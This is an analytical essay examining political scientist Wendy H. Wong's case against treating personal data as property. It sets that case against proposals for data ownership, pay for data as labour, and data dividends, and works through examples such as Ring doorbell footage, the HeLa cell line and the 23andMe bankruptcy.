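# Wendy H. Wong's case against treating personal data as property

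## The proposals to own or sell personal data, and Wong's answer

Wendy H. Wong, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, Okanagan, argues that people do not own the data that companies and governments record about them, and that making them owners would not fix what is wrong with the recording. Such data exist only because one party does something and another party decides to record it, so neither has a full claim to the result. She argues on human rights grounds that people should have a say in how others make and use data about them.

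Wong came to the subject from research on human rights and on non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which she had studied for nearly two decades. Her earlier books, *Internal Affairs* and *The Authority Trap*, examine how NGOs organise themselves and choose strategies. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *We, the Data* (2023), an interview, she traces her book of the same name to a conversation with a former adviser about what AI was doing to human life, and to her unease, after a maternity leave, about how people shared personal information online. MIT Press published the book in 2023, and it won the 2024 Balsillie Prize for Public Policy, a Canadian award. In the book, Wong (2023) begins with power and with the question of why people who all have a stake in something so rarely act on it together.

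Wong uses "datafication" to mean the recording, analysis and storage of everyday human activity as digital data. In her opening example, a doorbell camera made by Ring, an Amazon company, films someone walking past a house on the way to the bus. The pedestrian is the data source, the person whose activity the data record. Ring is a data collector, the body that decides what to record, then stores and analyses it. The homeowner fits neither role neatly. With a subscription, the homeowner can download the footage and keep it indefinitely, but police with a warrant can get it from Ring without the homeowner's consent. At least three parties could therefore claim to own the film: the pedestrian, Ring and the homeowner. Wong also invents a family, the Madeups, whose mother counts fifty of these doorbells on a ten-minute walk to the grocery store and objects that most of the people on film never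 chose to install one.

### Four ideas under one slogan

People who say "you should own your data" may mean any of four things, which differ in who holds the right, whether the holder can sell it and where the money comes from.

| Idea | Who holds the right | Can the holder sell it? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property right in data | The person the data are about | Yes, outright or by licence | Whoever buys or licenses the data |
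| Data-protection rights (access, correction, deletion) | The person the data are about | No, though California lets companies pay people not to use one of them | Nobody pays the holder |
| Pay for data as labour | The person whose activity produces the data | The holder sells work, for a wage | The company that uses the data |
| Data dividend | Everyone the scheme covers, such as a state's residents | Normally not; it is a claim to a payment | Companies, out of revenue, directly or through a levy |

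Treating personal data as property is the boldest of these proposals. Speakers on a panel convened by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, disagreed about how it would work (*Ownership or rights*, 2020). Brittany Kaiser, co-founder of the Own Your Data Foundation, compared it to renting out a house, where the parties sign an agreement, the tenant pays, and the owner can claim damages if the tenant breaks the terms. The institute worried about outright sale, which happens once and leaves the seller with no control over what the buyer does next. Kaiser's lease avoids this problem in principle, but the owner must still be able to find out that a company has broken the terms.

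Data-protection rights stay with a person after the data have gone elsewhere. The European Union treats them as fundamental and inalienable, so people cannot sign them away by contract. California separates these rights from property less strictly. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020, lets residents find out what a company has collected about them and who buys it, refuse the sale, and demand deletion. That November, voters approved a second law, Proposition 24, which added a right to correct data. But a business may also pay customers not to opt out of sales, so Californians can accept money for not using a right they cannot sell. Californians for Consumer Privacy, the group behind both laws, also blurred the distinction when it called the first one a victory for "privacy and data property rights".

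A property owner sells a thing that already exists, whereas a worker sells labour, usually over time, and can join with other workers to bargain over the rate. Phenomenal World's *Data as Property?* (2020) warns against putting much weight on this difference, because lawyers can readily turn labour into property and vice versa. Partners in a firm, for instance, contribute work and take profits as if they were shareholders.

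A data dividend does not require anyone to own data. A government could tax what companies earn from data and divide the proceeds among residents without deciding how much each person's data earned. But the politicians who popularized the phrase "data dividend" linked it to ownership.

### The proposals and what became of them

The economic case for paying people came first. Jaron Lanier, a technologist, suggested the idea in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* and developed it with the economist Glen Weyl and three co-authors in a short academic paper, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018). They argue that the digital economy treats user data as capital that companies create by watching willing people. This overlooks the users' part in making the data, weakens their incentives, spreads the gains unequally and feeds fears of automation. Treating data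 at least partly as labour, they say, could restore a working market for what users contribute. They expected resistance from "data monopsonists", the few dominant buyers who have profited from getting data free, and hoped that competition, a data labour movement and regulation would counter it. Wong starts from nearly the same premise, that users help to create data, but she concludes that "mine" is the wrong word for it rather than that companies owe users a wage.

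Gavin Newsom, then newly elected governor of California, gave the dividend its name in American politics. In his *State of the State Address* on 12 February 2019, he said that consumers should share in the wealth created from their data and that he had asked his team to develop "a new Data Dividend for Californians" (Newsom, 2019). He based the proposal on ownership, saying "your data has value, and it belongs to you". He did not specify a rate, a method of payment, or whether companies would pay residents directly or pay the state.

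The next year Andrew Yang, a former candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, proposed a mechanism in *Make tech companies pay you for your data*, a newspaper article announcing the Data Dividend Project. "The data generated by our activities should be owned by us," he wrote (Yang, 2020). The project was a public-benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. California's privacy act lets consumers name an "authorized agent" to exercise their privacy rights, and people who signed up would name the project as theirs. Once it represented enough people, it could refuse on behalf of all of them to let a company sell their data. The company would have to honour the refusals, pay, or risk losing the data its business ran on, and the project would pass any money on to its members. Yang wanted a million people to join, according to *Yang launches Data Dividend Project*,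 a notice from the IAPP, the privacy profession's association. Although he argued that people should own their data, his plan relied on data-protection law and on bargaining collectively, as a trade union does.

That November Yang made the ownership claim in court, in support of people suing Google. Accused of stealing data, Google had argued that the data were not property. Yang (2020), in *Brief of Andrew Yang and the Data Dividend Project as Amici Curiae*, replied that California's privacy law already treats them as property. He argued that the right to refuse a sale resembles an owner's right to exclude others, that the right to deletion works like a ban on trespass, and that the provision for payments shows that data have a price. The project, which by then represented tens of thousands of consumers, conceded that courts had not uniformly accepted its view. The analogy also does not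 establish that data are property, since patients can refuse an operation without holding their bodies as saleable property, and a right to exclude others can rest equally well on privacy or dignity.

All three proposals aimed to spread wealth, and that is a good argument for them. Newsom's line came just after he had told legislators that many working parents earn less than their own parents did at the same age. Lanier and Weyl, explaining the labour proposal for a wider audience, hoped that payment for data would bring income and a new source of meaning to people whose occupations machines might take over. Yang thought that citizens facing companies with "billions of dollars and hundreds of lawyers" needed someone to bargain for them. *Data as Property?*, published in Phenomenal World, criticises ownership schemes but credits them with a promise of redistribution that reforms built on dignity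 and rights do not make. That is a fair challenge to Wong, whose own proposal is built on dignity and rights.

None of the three had become law by late 2026. StateScoop's *On 'data dividend' concept, California's Gov. Newsom searches for workable strategy* described the governor's details as fuzzy in the week of the speech. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom and lawmakers bow to Google, sticking it to the news industry* (2024) reported that "nothing came of" the idea. The column also describes a related proposal by a state senator, Steve Glazer, for a "data extract fee" on platforms taking more than $2.5 billion a year from advertising to Californians. The fee would have raised about $1 billion a year, half of it for tax credits towards reporters' salaries and 40 per cent for schools, with no payments to residents. Newsom regarded it as a tax and would not sign it. It is unclear whether Yang's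 project still bargains for anyone, and data as labour remains an academic proposal.

People are still proposing these ideas. In August 2026 a start-up, Verb, opened a marketplace where people sell selected personal data directly to companies, including AI developers, and "get to name the price", according to the headline of the International Business Times' *A New Startup Wants To Pay People For Their Personal Data* (2026). This is individual sale in its simplest form. Two months earlier Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill that takes the opposite approach, described in Wright's *Bernie Sanders' New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year* (2026). It would create a public fund worth roughly $7 trillion, holding half of the leading American AI companies, and pay taxpayers $1,000 a year from it. Sanders argues that these companies built their systems from the intellectual and creative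 work of all humanity, so nobody would have to show that any particular data were theirs. The bill resembles Newsom's data dividend, but is based on shares in the companies instead of personal data.

### Wong's objection to "data rights"

Wong comments on these ideas most directly in Applause's *Human Rights in the Data Age*, a 2023 podcast interview. Asked how human rights differ from data rights, she said that people who talk about data rights tend to think in terms of markets, reasoning that "my data" belongs to me and so I should be able to claim its value. She thinks this is inaccurate, because a collector has to do the work of making, storing and analysing the data. She also thinks this framing directs people to the wrong problem, because treating the matter as "a market relationship" and data as a special kind of property does little to explain what is troubling about datafication.

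Wong does not deny that money matters, but she told Applause that people's inability to claim monetary value from data is "only one part of what's changed". The rest is social and political, and includes how people relate to one another. The Ring doorbell illustrates this, although she does not use it to make this point. If Ring paid pedestrians a few cents each time they appeared on film, they would be slightly richer, but the street would be under the same surveillance. The police could still access the same footage, and neighbours would still watch one another.

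Wong also raises a moral objection. Discussing chatbots that imitate the dead, she asks whether we treat data as coming from human beings, who have inherent worth, or as "just commodities to be traded on the market". She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that the habit of discussing data in individual, market terms comes from companies and Western societies that think of people as consumers. She proposes replacing the usual legal term, "data subject", with "data stakeholder", meaning a person entitled to a say in how data about people are made and used. Wong writes that everyone can be a stakeholder, even those who can't afford to be shareholders. She does not want data collection to stop, because governments and companies can use what they know about populations to improve lives.

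Wong's objection to markets does not apply to everything called data rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, uses the term for protections such as access and deletion, which involve no sale, and recommends them as an alternative to ownership. Wong criticizes these protections separately because they depend on each individual's consent and do not cover de-identified data, meaning data stripped of the details that identify a person. She says some of the most important data are de-identified but still come from human beings.

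Wong does not mention a data dividend, Newsom or Yang in her answer about data rights or in the opening chapter of her book. In that chapter she cites Lanier as one of several writers who have shown that invisible data have tangible effects on people's lives, but she does not discuss his proposal for pay. Any conclusion about her view of dividends is therefore an inference from her wider argument, and it depends on how the dividend is justified. Newsom's version includes the claim that data "belongs to you", which conflicts with her rejection of ownership. A levy shared equally among residents does not require that claim, and she could consistently accept one as a way of sharing wealth while denying that it gives anybody a say over what companies record.

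## Why jointly made data are hard to own

Wong's rejection of the word "mine" rests on an account of how data about people come into being. She develops it in chapter 3 of *We, the Data* and gives shorter versions in the opening chapter, in interviews and in a summary for the Next Big Idea Club, a book subscription service. The shorter versions yield this argument:

1. Data about people need both a source and a collector.
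2. Many data have several sources, because one record can capture more than one person and because collectors use records of some people to make predictions about others.
3. Neither a source nor a collector therefore has a full claim to the data.
4. An individual owner has a full claim, which includes the power to exclude everyone else and to sell.
5. Individual ownership therefore does not suit data about people.

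Wong's argument depends on the premise about exclusion and sale, though she leaves it implicit. She calls the relation between source and collector co-creation. She writes that the source is "half of the equation", so few data are truly yours, even data about your innermost feelings. "Few" allows exceptions. Someone who keeps a diary on an offline computer is both source and collector, and the argument does not rule out her owning the file.

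Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that a company would learn little of use from one person's data and gains its power by sorting records of millions or billions of people into groups. Viljoen builds a legal theory on a similar observation in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), treating data as social relations and arguing that they create interests above the level of the individual, which individual rights cannot represent. Wong, Duncan and Lake also describe data as co-created in a paper on why governments have struggled to govern data.

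The weakest step in Wong's argument is the inference that, because both parties are necessary, neither has a full claim. A portrait photograph needs a sitter and a photographer, yet the copyright normally goes to the photographer alone. Wong therefore needs a further reason why the collector's work should not give it a full claim, and she appeals to human dignity. She argues that data about people come from bearers of rights, so collectors ought not to treat the data as "mere objects" to sort and process. This is a reason to limit the collector's claim, whereas the case against the source's claim rests on the work that the collector put in.

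### Stickiness

Co-creation is one of four features that make data what Wong calls "sticky", or hard to get rid of. The others are that data are mundane, effectively permanent and linked. Some of the four features count more strongly against ownership than others.

Data are mundane because they record ordinary activities that people can hardly avoid, such as walking, taking a bus or using a search engine. Poon (2024), in *On data's 'practical immortality'*, a review of the book, quotes some of Wong's examples, including the way someone shakes a computer mouse while thinking. Their mundanity makes data hard to own in practice, because nobody can keep track of all the records they generate in a day, though it does not by itself prevent data from being property. It also makes it less clear what a person would own. According to the same passage, by 2016 researchers could identify a person from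 the location data of as few as two apps.

Permanence is a more serious obstacle. Wong accepts that collectors sometimes delete data, but she argues that people do not know where copies have gone, so they may as well assume that the data will last forever. Her example is Rafaela Aldaco, a single mother who lost a place in a housing programme because a tenant-screening report showed a battery conviction from when she was eighteen. Aldaco had done community service and probation in exchange for having the conviction removed from her record. She sued the screening company, RentGrow, and lost. An owner who cannot find the copies cannot exclude anybody from them, but someone whose bicycle is stolen cannot exclude the thief either, and still owns the bicycle. Permanence therefore shows that a property right in data would be weak, not that nobody could hold one. Ownership would also have been an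 odd remedy for Aldaco, because the state had made the record and she needed a rule that stopped companies from reporting it.

Data are linked because collectors pool them, sell them and combine them with other data. Samantha Johnson was looking for an apartment in Oregon in 2018 when automated background reports listed burglary, drug offences and much else under her name. The software had confused her with five other women. Wong uses the story to show that stickiness burdens some people more than others, but it also supports a good argument against ownership that she does not make. Even if Johnson had owned all the data about herself, she would have had no claim over the records that harmed her, because they were about other people.

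The permanence and linkage of data therefore limit what owners could do with their property right, but only co-creation is relevant to who should have that right.

### Who could own the doorbell film

The Ring doorbell involves four parties if we count the police along with the homeowner, the passer-by and the company. Wong gave the facts about Ring below in 2023. The entries on co-ownership are hypothetical.

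| Party | What could it own? | What could it sell? | What could it veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | The doorbell, and perhaps a downloaded copy of the film | That copy, within the limits of privacy law | Recording at that door, but not a warrant served on Ring |
| Passer-by | Nothing at present; a share of the film if the law made sources co-owners | Nothing at present, for want of a copy | Nothing at present; every use of the film if all co-owners had to agree |
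| Ring | Its servers and software, and perhaps the copies it stores | Access to the film, within the limits of its contracts and privacy law | Informal requests for the film, but not a valid warrant |
| Police | Nothing in the film itself; they hold copies as evidence | Nothing | Nothing, though a warrant lets them override a refusal |

A passer-by supplies the activity that a doorbell camera records but gets the least from the footage. Making passers-by co-owners would correct that, but it could also let them block legitimate uses. The Madeups, Wong's invented family, widen their doorbell's field of view after neighbours complain about stolen parcels. If the camera films a theft, the thief is as much a source of the data as anyone else on the pavement. If every source had a veto, the thief could forbid the family to show the footage to anyone. Lawmakers could add exceptions for crime, journalism,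 insurance claims and safety, but they would then have a set of rules about acceptable uses that would settle most disputes regardless of who owned the footage.

The homeowner can switch off the doorbell, but one of the Madeups' sons points out that the other doorbells on the street would go on recording. One household's decision therefore hardly affects whether a pedestrian is recorded. Wong argues more generally that private decisions to install these devices have collective effects.

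Owning the footage would protect a pedestrian least against the police. When Wong wrote, Ring had partnerships with at least 1,800 American law enforcement agencies. Since 2021 the company had made police ask for footage publicly through its Neighbors app, but they could still get it with a warrant. A warrant overrides property rights, so police with one can search a house even if the suspect owns it. A pedestrian worried about police use of the footage needs limits on what Ring keeps and on when judges grant warrants.

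### Henrietta Lacks's cells

Wong applies the idea of co-creation to human tissue in her essay *Who owns data about you?*. Henrietta Lacks was a Black woman from Baltimore who died of cervical cancer in 1951. Without her knowledge, her medical team had sent some of her cancer cells to a laboratory, where they kept multiplying. Scientists still use the HeLa cell line, which contributed to polio and COVID-19 vaccines. Wong calls HeLa a co-creation because it could not exist without both Lacks and the scientists. She objects that for decades only one co-creator made money from it. She compares the law's treatment of tissue with the habit of calling data "exhaust", which she thinks dehumanises the people whose behaviour produced the data.

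The essay cites three legal disputes, and the court records differ from its account of them. The first is *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), decided by the Supreme Court of California. Wong attributes the ruling to the US Supreme Court and writes that it deemed separated body parts "garbage". John Moore had leukaemia, and surgeons at the University of California, Los Angeles removed his spleen in 1976. He alleged that his doctor, David Golde, had arranged beforehand to use parts of the spleen for research, and then had him travel from Seattle for further samples until 1983 without revealing a financial interest. The university patented a cell line grown from Moore's cells. A biotechnology company agreed to pay Golde and the university at least $330,000 over three years, and Golde acquired rights to 75,000 of its shares.

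Moore sued for conversion, the legal wrong of interfering with someone else's property. The court rejected that claim but allowed him to sue Golde for failing to disclose his own interests. The word "garbage" overstates the ruling. The majority relied partly on a state law requiring disposal of human tissue after scientific use, but it declined to hold that removed cells can never be property.

*Moore* supports Wong's case in one respect. The majority reasoned that the law can protect privacy and dignity without treating them as property, because a duty to disclose protects patients directly. Wong takes much the same view of data. But the court also held that the patented cell line was legally distinct from Moore's cells and was the product of the researchers' inventive effort. Both sides had contributed to the cell line, but this did not prevent the researchers' side from keeping full legal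 ownership of it.

The protection Moore did receive is also hard to extend to data. It rested on Golde's duty of disclosure as Moore's doctor, and the researcher, the university and the companies had no such duty of their own. Ring has no relationship of trust with people who walk past its cameras, so a legislature would have to impose a duty of disclosure on it.

Wong writes that another case, *Washington University v. Catalona* (2007), rejected ownership claims based on a "feeling" that tissue belongs to the person it came from, but the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit decided it under the law of gifts. William Catalona, a urologist, had helped build a large store of tissue and blood for prostate cancer research. When he moved to another university, about 6,000 research participants signed forms asking for their samples to go with him. The court ruled that they had already given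 the samples to Washington University, whose consent forms used the word "donation". Missouri law defines a gift as a transfer of property by its owner, so the court's reasoning fits better with the view that participants had once owned their samples than with the view that nobody can own them.

The participants could still withdraw from the research, and the university promised in its brochure to destroy their samples on request, but they could not decide who received the samples. Withdrawal and destruction resemble rights in data-protection law, and the participants had them even though the university owned the samples. This makes *Catalona* more useful to Wong than her description of it suggests.

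The third dispute began in October 2021, when Lacks's estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sold products made with HeLa cells. The legal ground was unjust enrichment, though Wong says that the family's case centred on a human rights claim, which may describe their grievance. Unjust enrichment is the claim that one party has gained at another's expense and ought not to keep the gain without paying. The claimant need not own anything that the other party holds. For example, a doctor who treats an unconscious stranger in an emergency can recover a reasonable fee in this way without owning any part of the patient. Thermo Fisher settled in July 2023 for an undisclosed sum, so no court decided whether the estate's argument was sound. The case still shows how a person who is the source of data might seek payment without becoming an owner.

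Cells also differ from data in ways that matter for ownership. Toomey's *Property's Boundaries* (2023) defends the theory that owning something means controlling it. On this theory, people can own cells, organs and even corpses, but not genes or personal data, because nobody can control that sort of information. Toomey thus agrees with Wong about data, but distinguishes data from cells, whereas Wong compares them. But the Petrie-Flom Center's *We May Not Own Our Bodies. Should We?* (2023), a commentary from a health law centre at Harvard, notes that cells are both physical objects and a source of data, a combination that property law handles badly.

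Lack of control may be a better argument for Wong than co-creation. She writes, in a passage that Poon quotes, that data are "out of our control once they are created". But basing ownership on control could also favour collectors, since a company that keeps data secret controls them for a time.

### Shared and narrower forms of property

Wong's argument counts against giving data a sole owner, but two people who make something together often own it together. Joint authors of a song, for example, share the copyright. In the United States, either author can license the song without asking the other, but must share the profits. In Britain, each needs the other's consent. Suppose the law treated Ring and a pedestrian as joint authors of a film. Under the American rule, Ring could license the film without asking the pedestrian, but would owe them a share of the profits. Under the British rule,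 every pedestrian in the film, even one stealing a parcel, could veto its use, and with so many vetoes the film would be unusable.

Joint authors also usually know each other and have chosen to work together. Wong points out that people do not choose the groups algorithms sort them into, and seldom know which groups they are in. She uses this to explain why people find it hard to act politically on data, but it applies equally to co-owners, who would have to find one another before they could decide anything.

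Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, proposes a collective owner instead. In *Data as Collectively Generated Patterns* (2021), he argues that the value lies in patterns that emerge from many people's activity, which no individual or company produces alone. He draws on Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist who argued in 1609 that no nation could own the sea, and concludes that the collective should control data by default. Risse thus accepts Wong's premises about how data arise and still speaks of ownership. Her best reply would be that an owner must be able to make decisions. A First Nation that claims collective ownership of data about its members has institutions that can make them, but the millions of people whom an advertising system has classed as likely to move house do not. This reply is an inference from her remarks on algorithmic groups, and it would no longer hold if someone built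 the missing institutions.

In *Own Data?* (2021), Patrik Hummel, Matthias Braun and Peter Dabrock question whether people who claim to own their data mean property at all. They interpret such claims as demands for redistribution, meaning a fairer share of the wealth that data produce, and for recognition, meaning respect for the people the data describe. If they are right, proving that data cannot be property does not address what people mean by "my data". Wong can reply that "stakeholder" expresses the demand for recognition better than "owner" does, because it does not imply that a person's standing is for sale. She says less about redistribution, but her complaint that only one co-creator profited from HeLa is a demand for it, and suggests that co-creation could justify a share of the money even where it does not justify ownership.

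A much narrower kind of property avoids the problem of co-creation. In *Data Property*, Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023) point out that under American law, someone who deletes your files may not have committed a legal wrong, whereas someone who destroys your car clearly has. They propose that a person who controls at least one copy of some data should count as possessing the data, and should be able to sue anyone who interferes with that possession. Other people could still use their own copies. A homeowner could sue a hacker who wiped the doorbell videos from her hard drive, no matter who else had helped to make them.

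Wong's argument does not rule out property in copies of data, because nobody would gain a full claim to information about another person. But the proposal does little about her concern, since companies with enormous stores of copies would gain a good deal and a pedestrian who has no copy would gain nothing. Legislators who adopted it would have to make clear that a person's right to have data deleted overrides a collector's property in its copies.

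Co-creation weakens the collector's claim as well as the source's. Ring records the film and the pedestrian supplies the behaviour it shows, so neither can claim it outright. But a collector depends less on ownership than a source would. Scassa's *Data Ownership* (2018) notes that most jurisdictions protect data as confidential information if the holder keeps them confidential, so a company can often shut others out without owning the data. If a court ruled that nobody owns doorbell films, Ring would still have the films on its servers and pedestrians would have no new power over them. Wong's case for giving pedestrians that power therefore rests on human rights, which people have whether or not they helped to make the data.

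## Why selling data or paying dividends falls short

Wong's argument from human rights would apply even if data were worth a lot of money to the people they describe. In the abstract of *Why data about people are so hard to govern*, Wong, Duncan and Lake (2025) also make an economic argument, that those people would get little for their data and could not bargain for more. A collector gains almost nothing by adding one data point to what it already holds, so an individual has little bargaining power. Collectors with the most data can use them most accurately, so a few large companies come to dominate. The value of data also depends on proprietary algorithms that find patterns in them.

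The abstract gives no figures, and its first two claims are in some tension. If one more record adds almost nothing, it is not obvious why a company with records of two billion people should do much better than a company with one billion. Tiny gains may add up across billions of advertisements, or the larger company may hold more kinds of data about each person. The claim about bargaining power does not depend on which explanation is right, because a small company could also ignore one person's refusal to sell.

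Proprietary algorithms also weaken sellers, who cannot see how a company's software uses their data and so cannot tell what price to ask. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, similarly objects to data dividends because companies know most about what data earn and have an interest in valuing them low. A bill in Oregon would have let companies set the value of people's health data. A government panel would do little better if it had to rely on the companies for its information.

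### How other people's sales lower the price

One explanation for low prices is that other people's data already reveal much of what a company wants to know about you. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this effect in a market where people own their data and can sell them.

Suppose a platform wants to predict some trait of two people, Ann and Ben, such as how much each will spend on travel. Each trait has a variance of 1, which measures the platform's uncertainty before it has any data. The two traits have a correlation of *r*. Each person's data consist of the trait plus random noise, also with a variance of 1.

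If only Ann sells, her data remove half of the platform's uncertainty about her. If only Ben sells, his data remove *r*²/2 of the uncertainty about Ann, although she has sold nothing. If both sell, their data together remove 2/(4 − *r*²) of that uncertainty, so once Ben has sold, Ann's data remove only a further 2/(4 − *r*²) − *r*²/2.

| Correlation between the traits | Uncertainty about Ann that Ben's data remove | Further uncertainty that Ann's data remove | Total |
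|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.408 | 0.533 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.222 | 0.627 |

If Ann values her privacy exactly as much as the platform values the information, the figures for her own data are also her price. The platform makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and she needs compensation only for the information her own sale reveals. The same is true of Ben. At a correlation of 0.9, the platform can buy from both for a total of 0.44, less than the 0.50 it would have to pay for only one person's data.

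The price falls further as more people sell. If a very large number of people had traits correlated at 0.9 with one another, the same method would give each of them a price below 0.01. This fits Wong and colleagues' claim that a data point is worth almost nothing. But someone whose traits were unrelated to anyone else's would still get 0.50. So a patient with a rare disease, whose records researchers cannot replace with another patient's, may have more bargaining power than Wong and colleagues suggest in their abstract.

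A low price for data does not show that people care little about privacy. At a correlation of 0.9, Ann and Ben would both sell even if each valued privacy at 2.8 times what the information was worth to the platform. Their combined loss would exceed the platform's gain, so Ann, Ben and the platform would be better off in total if the market closed. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

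In the model, trade is efficient when people value their privacy less than the platform values the information, though the platform takes more of the gain. The model supports Wong's narrower claim that one person's decision to sell affects other people, which a property right belonging to the seller does not prevent. It does not support her broader view that the market is the wrong way to think about data. The paper proposes to repair the market with taxes, or with an intermediary that alters each person's data to remove what it reveals about others.

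### How large a dividend might be

A data dividend could avoid individual bargaining by dividing a company's earnings among its users. EFF calculated that Facebook's revenue in 2019 averaged about $28 per user. Profit was smaller, and EFF expected a dividend of perhaps a few dollars a year.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, has become more profitable since then. For 2024, it reported a net profit of about $62 billion and about 3.35 billion people using at least one of its apps each day. If Meta gave up all that profit, each of those people would receive roughly $19 for the year. A 10% levy on that profit would yield less than $2 per person. A scheme limited to California could pay more per person, because advertisers spend far more to reach Americans than to reach most other people.

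The $19 is an average, not the value of one person's data to Meta. Meta's profit also comes from its software, brand and relationships with advertisers. The marginal value of one person's data is the profit Meta would lose if only those data disappeared. Even in the model, where data are the only source of gain, the average and marginal values differ. At a correlation of 0.9, the platform gains 1.25 from Ann and Ben together, an average of 0.63 each, but it would lose only 0.35 if one of them withdrew. It pays each of them 0.22.

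If one user demanded $19, Meta would do better to lose that user. But a legislature could require Meta to pay the average, since the company can't avoid a tax by dropping one person's data. A dividend could therefore pay people more than individual sales would, though the sum is modest.

### What a payment leaves unchanged

Wong told Applause that her book assesses the trade-offs of datafication through the values of autonomy, dignity, equality and community. She did not assess a payment scheme against each value, but her remarks suggest how she would judge one.

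On autonomy, Wong told UBC Okanagan, her university, that companies build profiles of people and "steer us toward particular outcomes". A company that paid its users $19 a year could still steer them. Payment also fits poorly with her concern for dignity, since she objects to treating data from human beings as commodities. On community, she points out that friends post pictures of people who never agreed to it, and paying whoever posts a picture doesn't help the person in it.

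Wong's argument is harder to make about equality, because an equal payment to everyone is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so a dividend would reduce income inequality a little. Wong is more concerned with unequal treatment and with the gap between the few people who understand data systems and the many who do not. A dividend would change neither, unless the government spent the money on education instead of paying it out.

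Critics argue that paying people for their data could make matters worse. EFF expects dividends to appeal most to people for whom small sums matter, which would encourage poorer Americans to put more data into systems that already discriminate against them. It also objects that market prices don't reflect the harm data can do. Companies sell lists of 1,000 people with conditions such as depression or anorexia for $79, about eight cents a person. A person's location may cost less than a penny, but may endanger that person's life in the wrong hands.

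Jeni Tennison, writing for the Open Data Institute in Britain, worries that payment rewards people for sharing too much. Her example is the app through which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook data. The app paid its first users $1 or $2 for access to their Facebook data and that of any friends who hadn't changed their default settings, so these users in effect sold their friends' privacy along with their own. The app ended up with data on 50 million people, by the count at the time.

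These objections are strongest where the payment depends on handing over data. Even there, a poor user might reply that she already gives her data away for nothing, so refusing her the money does not protect her. EFF answers that the law should change what companies may take by default. Under its proposals, companies would need consent to use people's information and would have to process as little of it as possible, and individuals could sue over violations. But a government could adopt all these rules and still tax the profits.

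### Dividends without ownership

A tax-funded dividend shared equally among residents avoids most of the economic objections and does not require people to own their data. Nobody would have to bargain with Meta, and it would not matter that one person's data have almost no marginal value. The dividend would give people no reason to share more data, because the payment would not depend on what they shared. Tennison accepts part of this reasoning. She opposes paying people for data but wants better taxation of large technology firms to fund public services.

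In *What 'Rights' Do We Have*, a sceptical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, O'Sullivan (2019) compares the data dividend to Alaska's annual payment to residents from oil revenue. She objects that data, unlike oil, are not used up when someone uses them. That is a problem for treating data as property, but a government can tax profits from data as well as oil. The payments might still be small. Steve Glazer's proposed fee on platforms would have raised roughly $25 a year for each of California's 39 million residents.

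The design of the tax would also affect how much data companies collect. A tax on profits leaves a company with the same reason to collect data, and if payments to residents rose with those profits, residents would gain from more collection. A tax on each data transaction would discourage some transactions. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a uniform tax of this kind can improve welfare under some conditions.

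Supporters of data ownership have another reply, because many of them may not want ownership in the strict sense. In *Beyond Data Ownership*, Ignacio Cofone distinguishes a property right from what lawyers call a property rule. A property right binds everyone. If I owned the information that I had bought a banana, I could stop other shoppers from noticing it. A property rule requires only that anyone who acquires a right get the holder's consent and pay a price they both agree on. It could stop the shop from selling a record of my purchase without my consent, even if I didn't own the record. Cofone argues that most proposals for data ownership, including Yang's, amount to a property rule.

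If Cofone is right, Wong's argument from co-creation does not apply to many of the proposals she opposes. A pedestrian could have the right to stop Ring from selling footage of them without claiming to be its sole maker. But Cofone thinks relying on consent still fails, because people do not know what companies will do with their data and usually have to accept a company's terms or go without the service. Payment for the data they hand over also would not cover what the company later infers by combining it with other people's data.

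Cofone's most original objection concerns moral hazard, the economists' term for taking greater risks because someone else bears the consequences. Once a company has paid for data, it saves money by spending less on security, while a leak harms the people the data describe. His example is Grindr, a dating app that faced a large fine in Norway in 2021. Its take-it-or-leave-it privacy policy had allowed it to send sensitive user information to other companies. A higher upfront price would not solve this, because the company would have no more reason to take care after paying it. The kind of lease Brittany Kaiser proposes would help only if people could discover the breach.

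Cofone proposes letting people sue for harm even when a company has broken no specific privacy statute, and restricting companies to using data for the purpose for which they collected it. Unlike the argument about low prices, his would apply even if people could sell their data for thousands of dollars. It also applies to dividends, because a tax on revenue costs a careless company as much as a careful one. A dividend funded by such a tax would still need separate rules on security and use.

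### Two bankruptcies

Bankruptcy is a useful test of these arguments because a court may let a company sell its customers' data to a buyer they never chose. 23andMe, which tested customers' DNA for ancestry and health risks, sought bankruptcy protection in March 2025. Sherman (2025) reports in *Bankrupt Genetic Data* that a judge gave it permission to sell data about more than 15 million customers. In her 1 April Globe and Mail column, *The ills of Signal and 23andMe offer chilling lessons*, Wong used the case to illustrate how digital lives have unintended and often unpredictable consequences, and described DNA as some of the most personal and unique information about us.

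A person's genome is normally unique, but relatives share much of it. In The Conversation, Cofone pointed out that when someone sends in a sample, the company also learns about relatives who never agreed to a test. He was writing about a 2023 breach in which attackers broke into about 14,000 accounts, then used an opt-in feature for finding relatives to collect profile information on 6.9 million people. In the simple model, with a correlation of 0.5, roughly the genetic correlation between siblings, one sibling's data remove an eighth of the uncertainty about the other. Ownership would let a woman refuse to sell her genetic file, but her brother's file would still reveal something about her.

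Ownership might still have helped 23andMe's customers. A bankrupt company can sell only the rights it has, so if customers had owned their genetic data and merely licensed them to 23andMe, they could have argued that a new company needed a new licence. This case for property is stronger than Wong's economic argument allows, because it depends on the power to refuse rather than on the price. Ownership would not have helped anyone who had sold the data outright. Cohen (2025), a Harvard law professor, identified the weakness of the present system, which relies on privacy policies to protect consumers while treating their data as a valuable asset.

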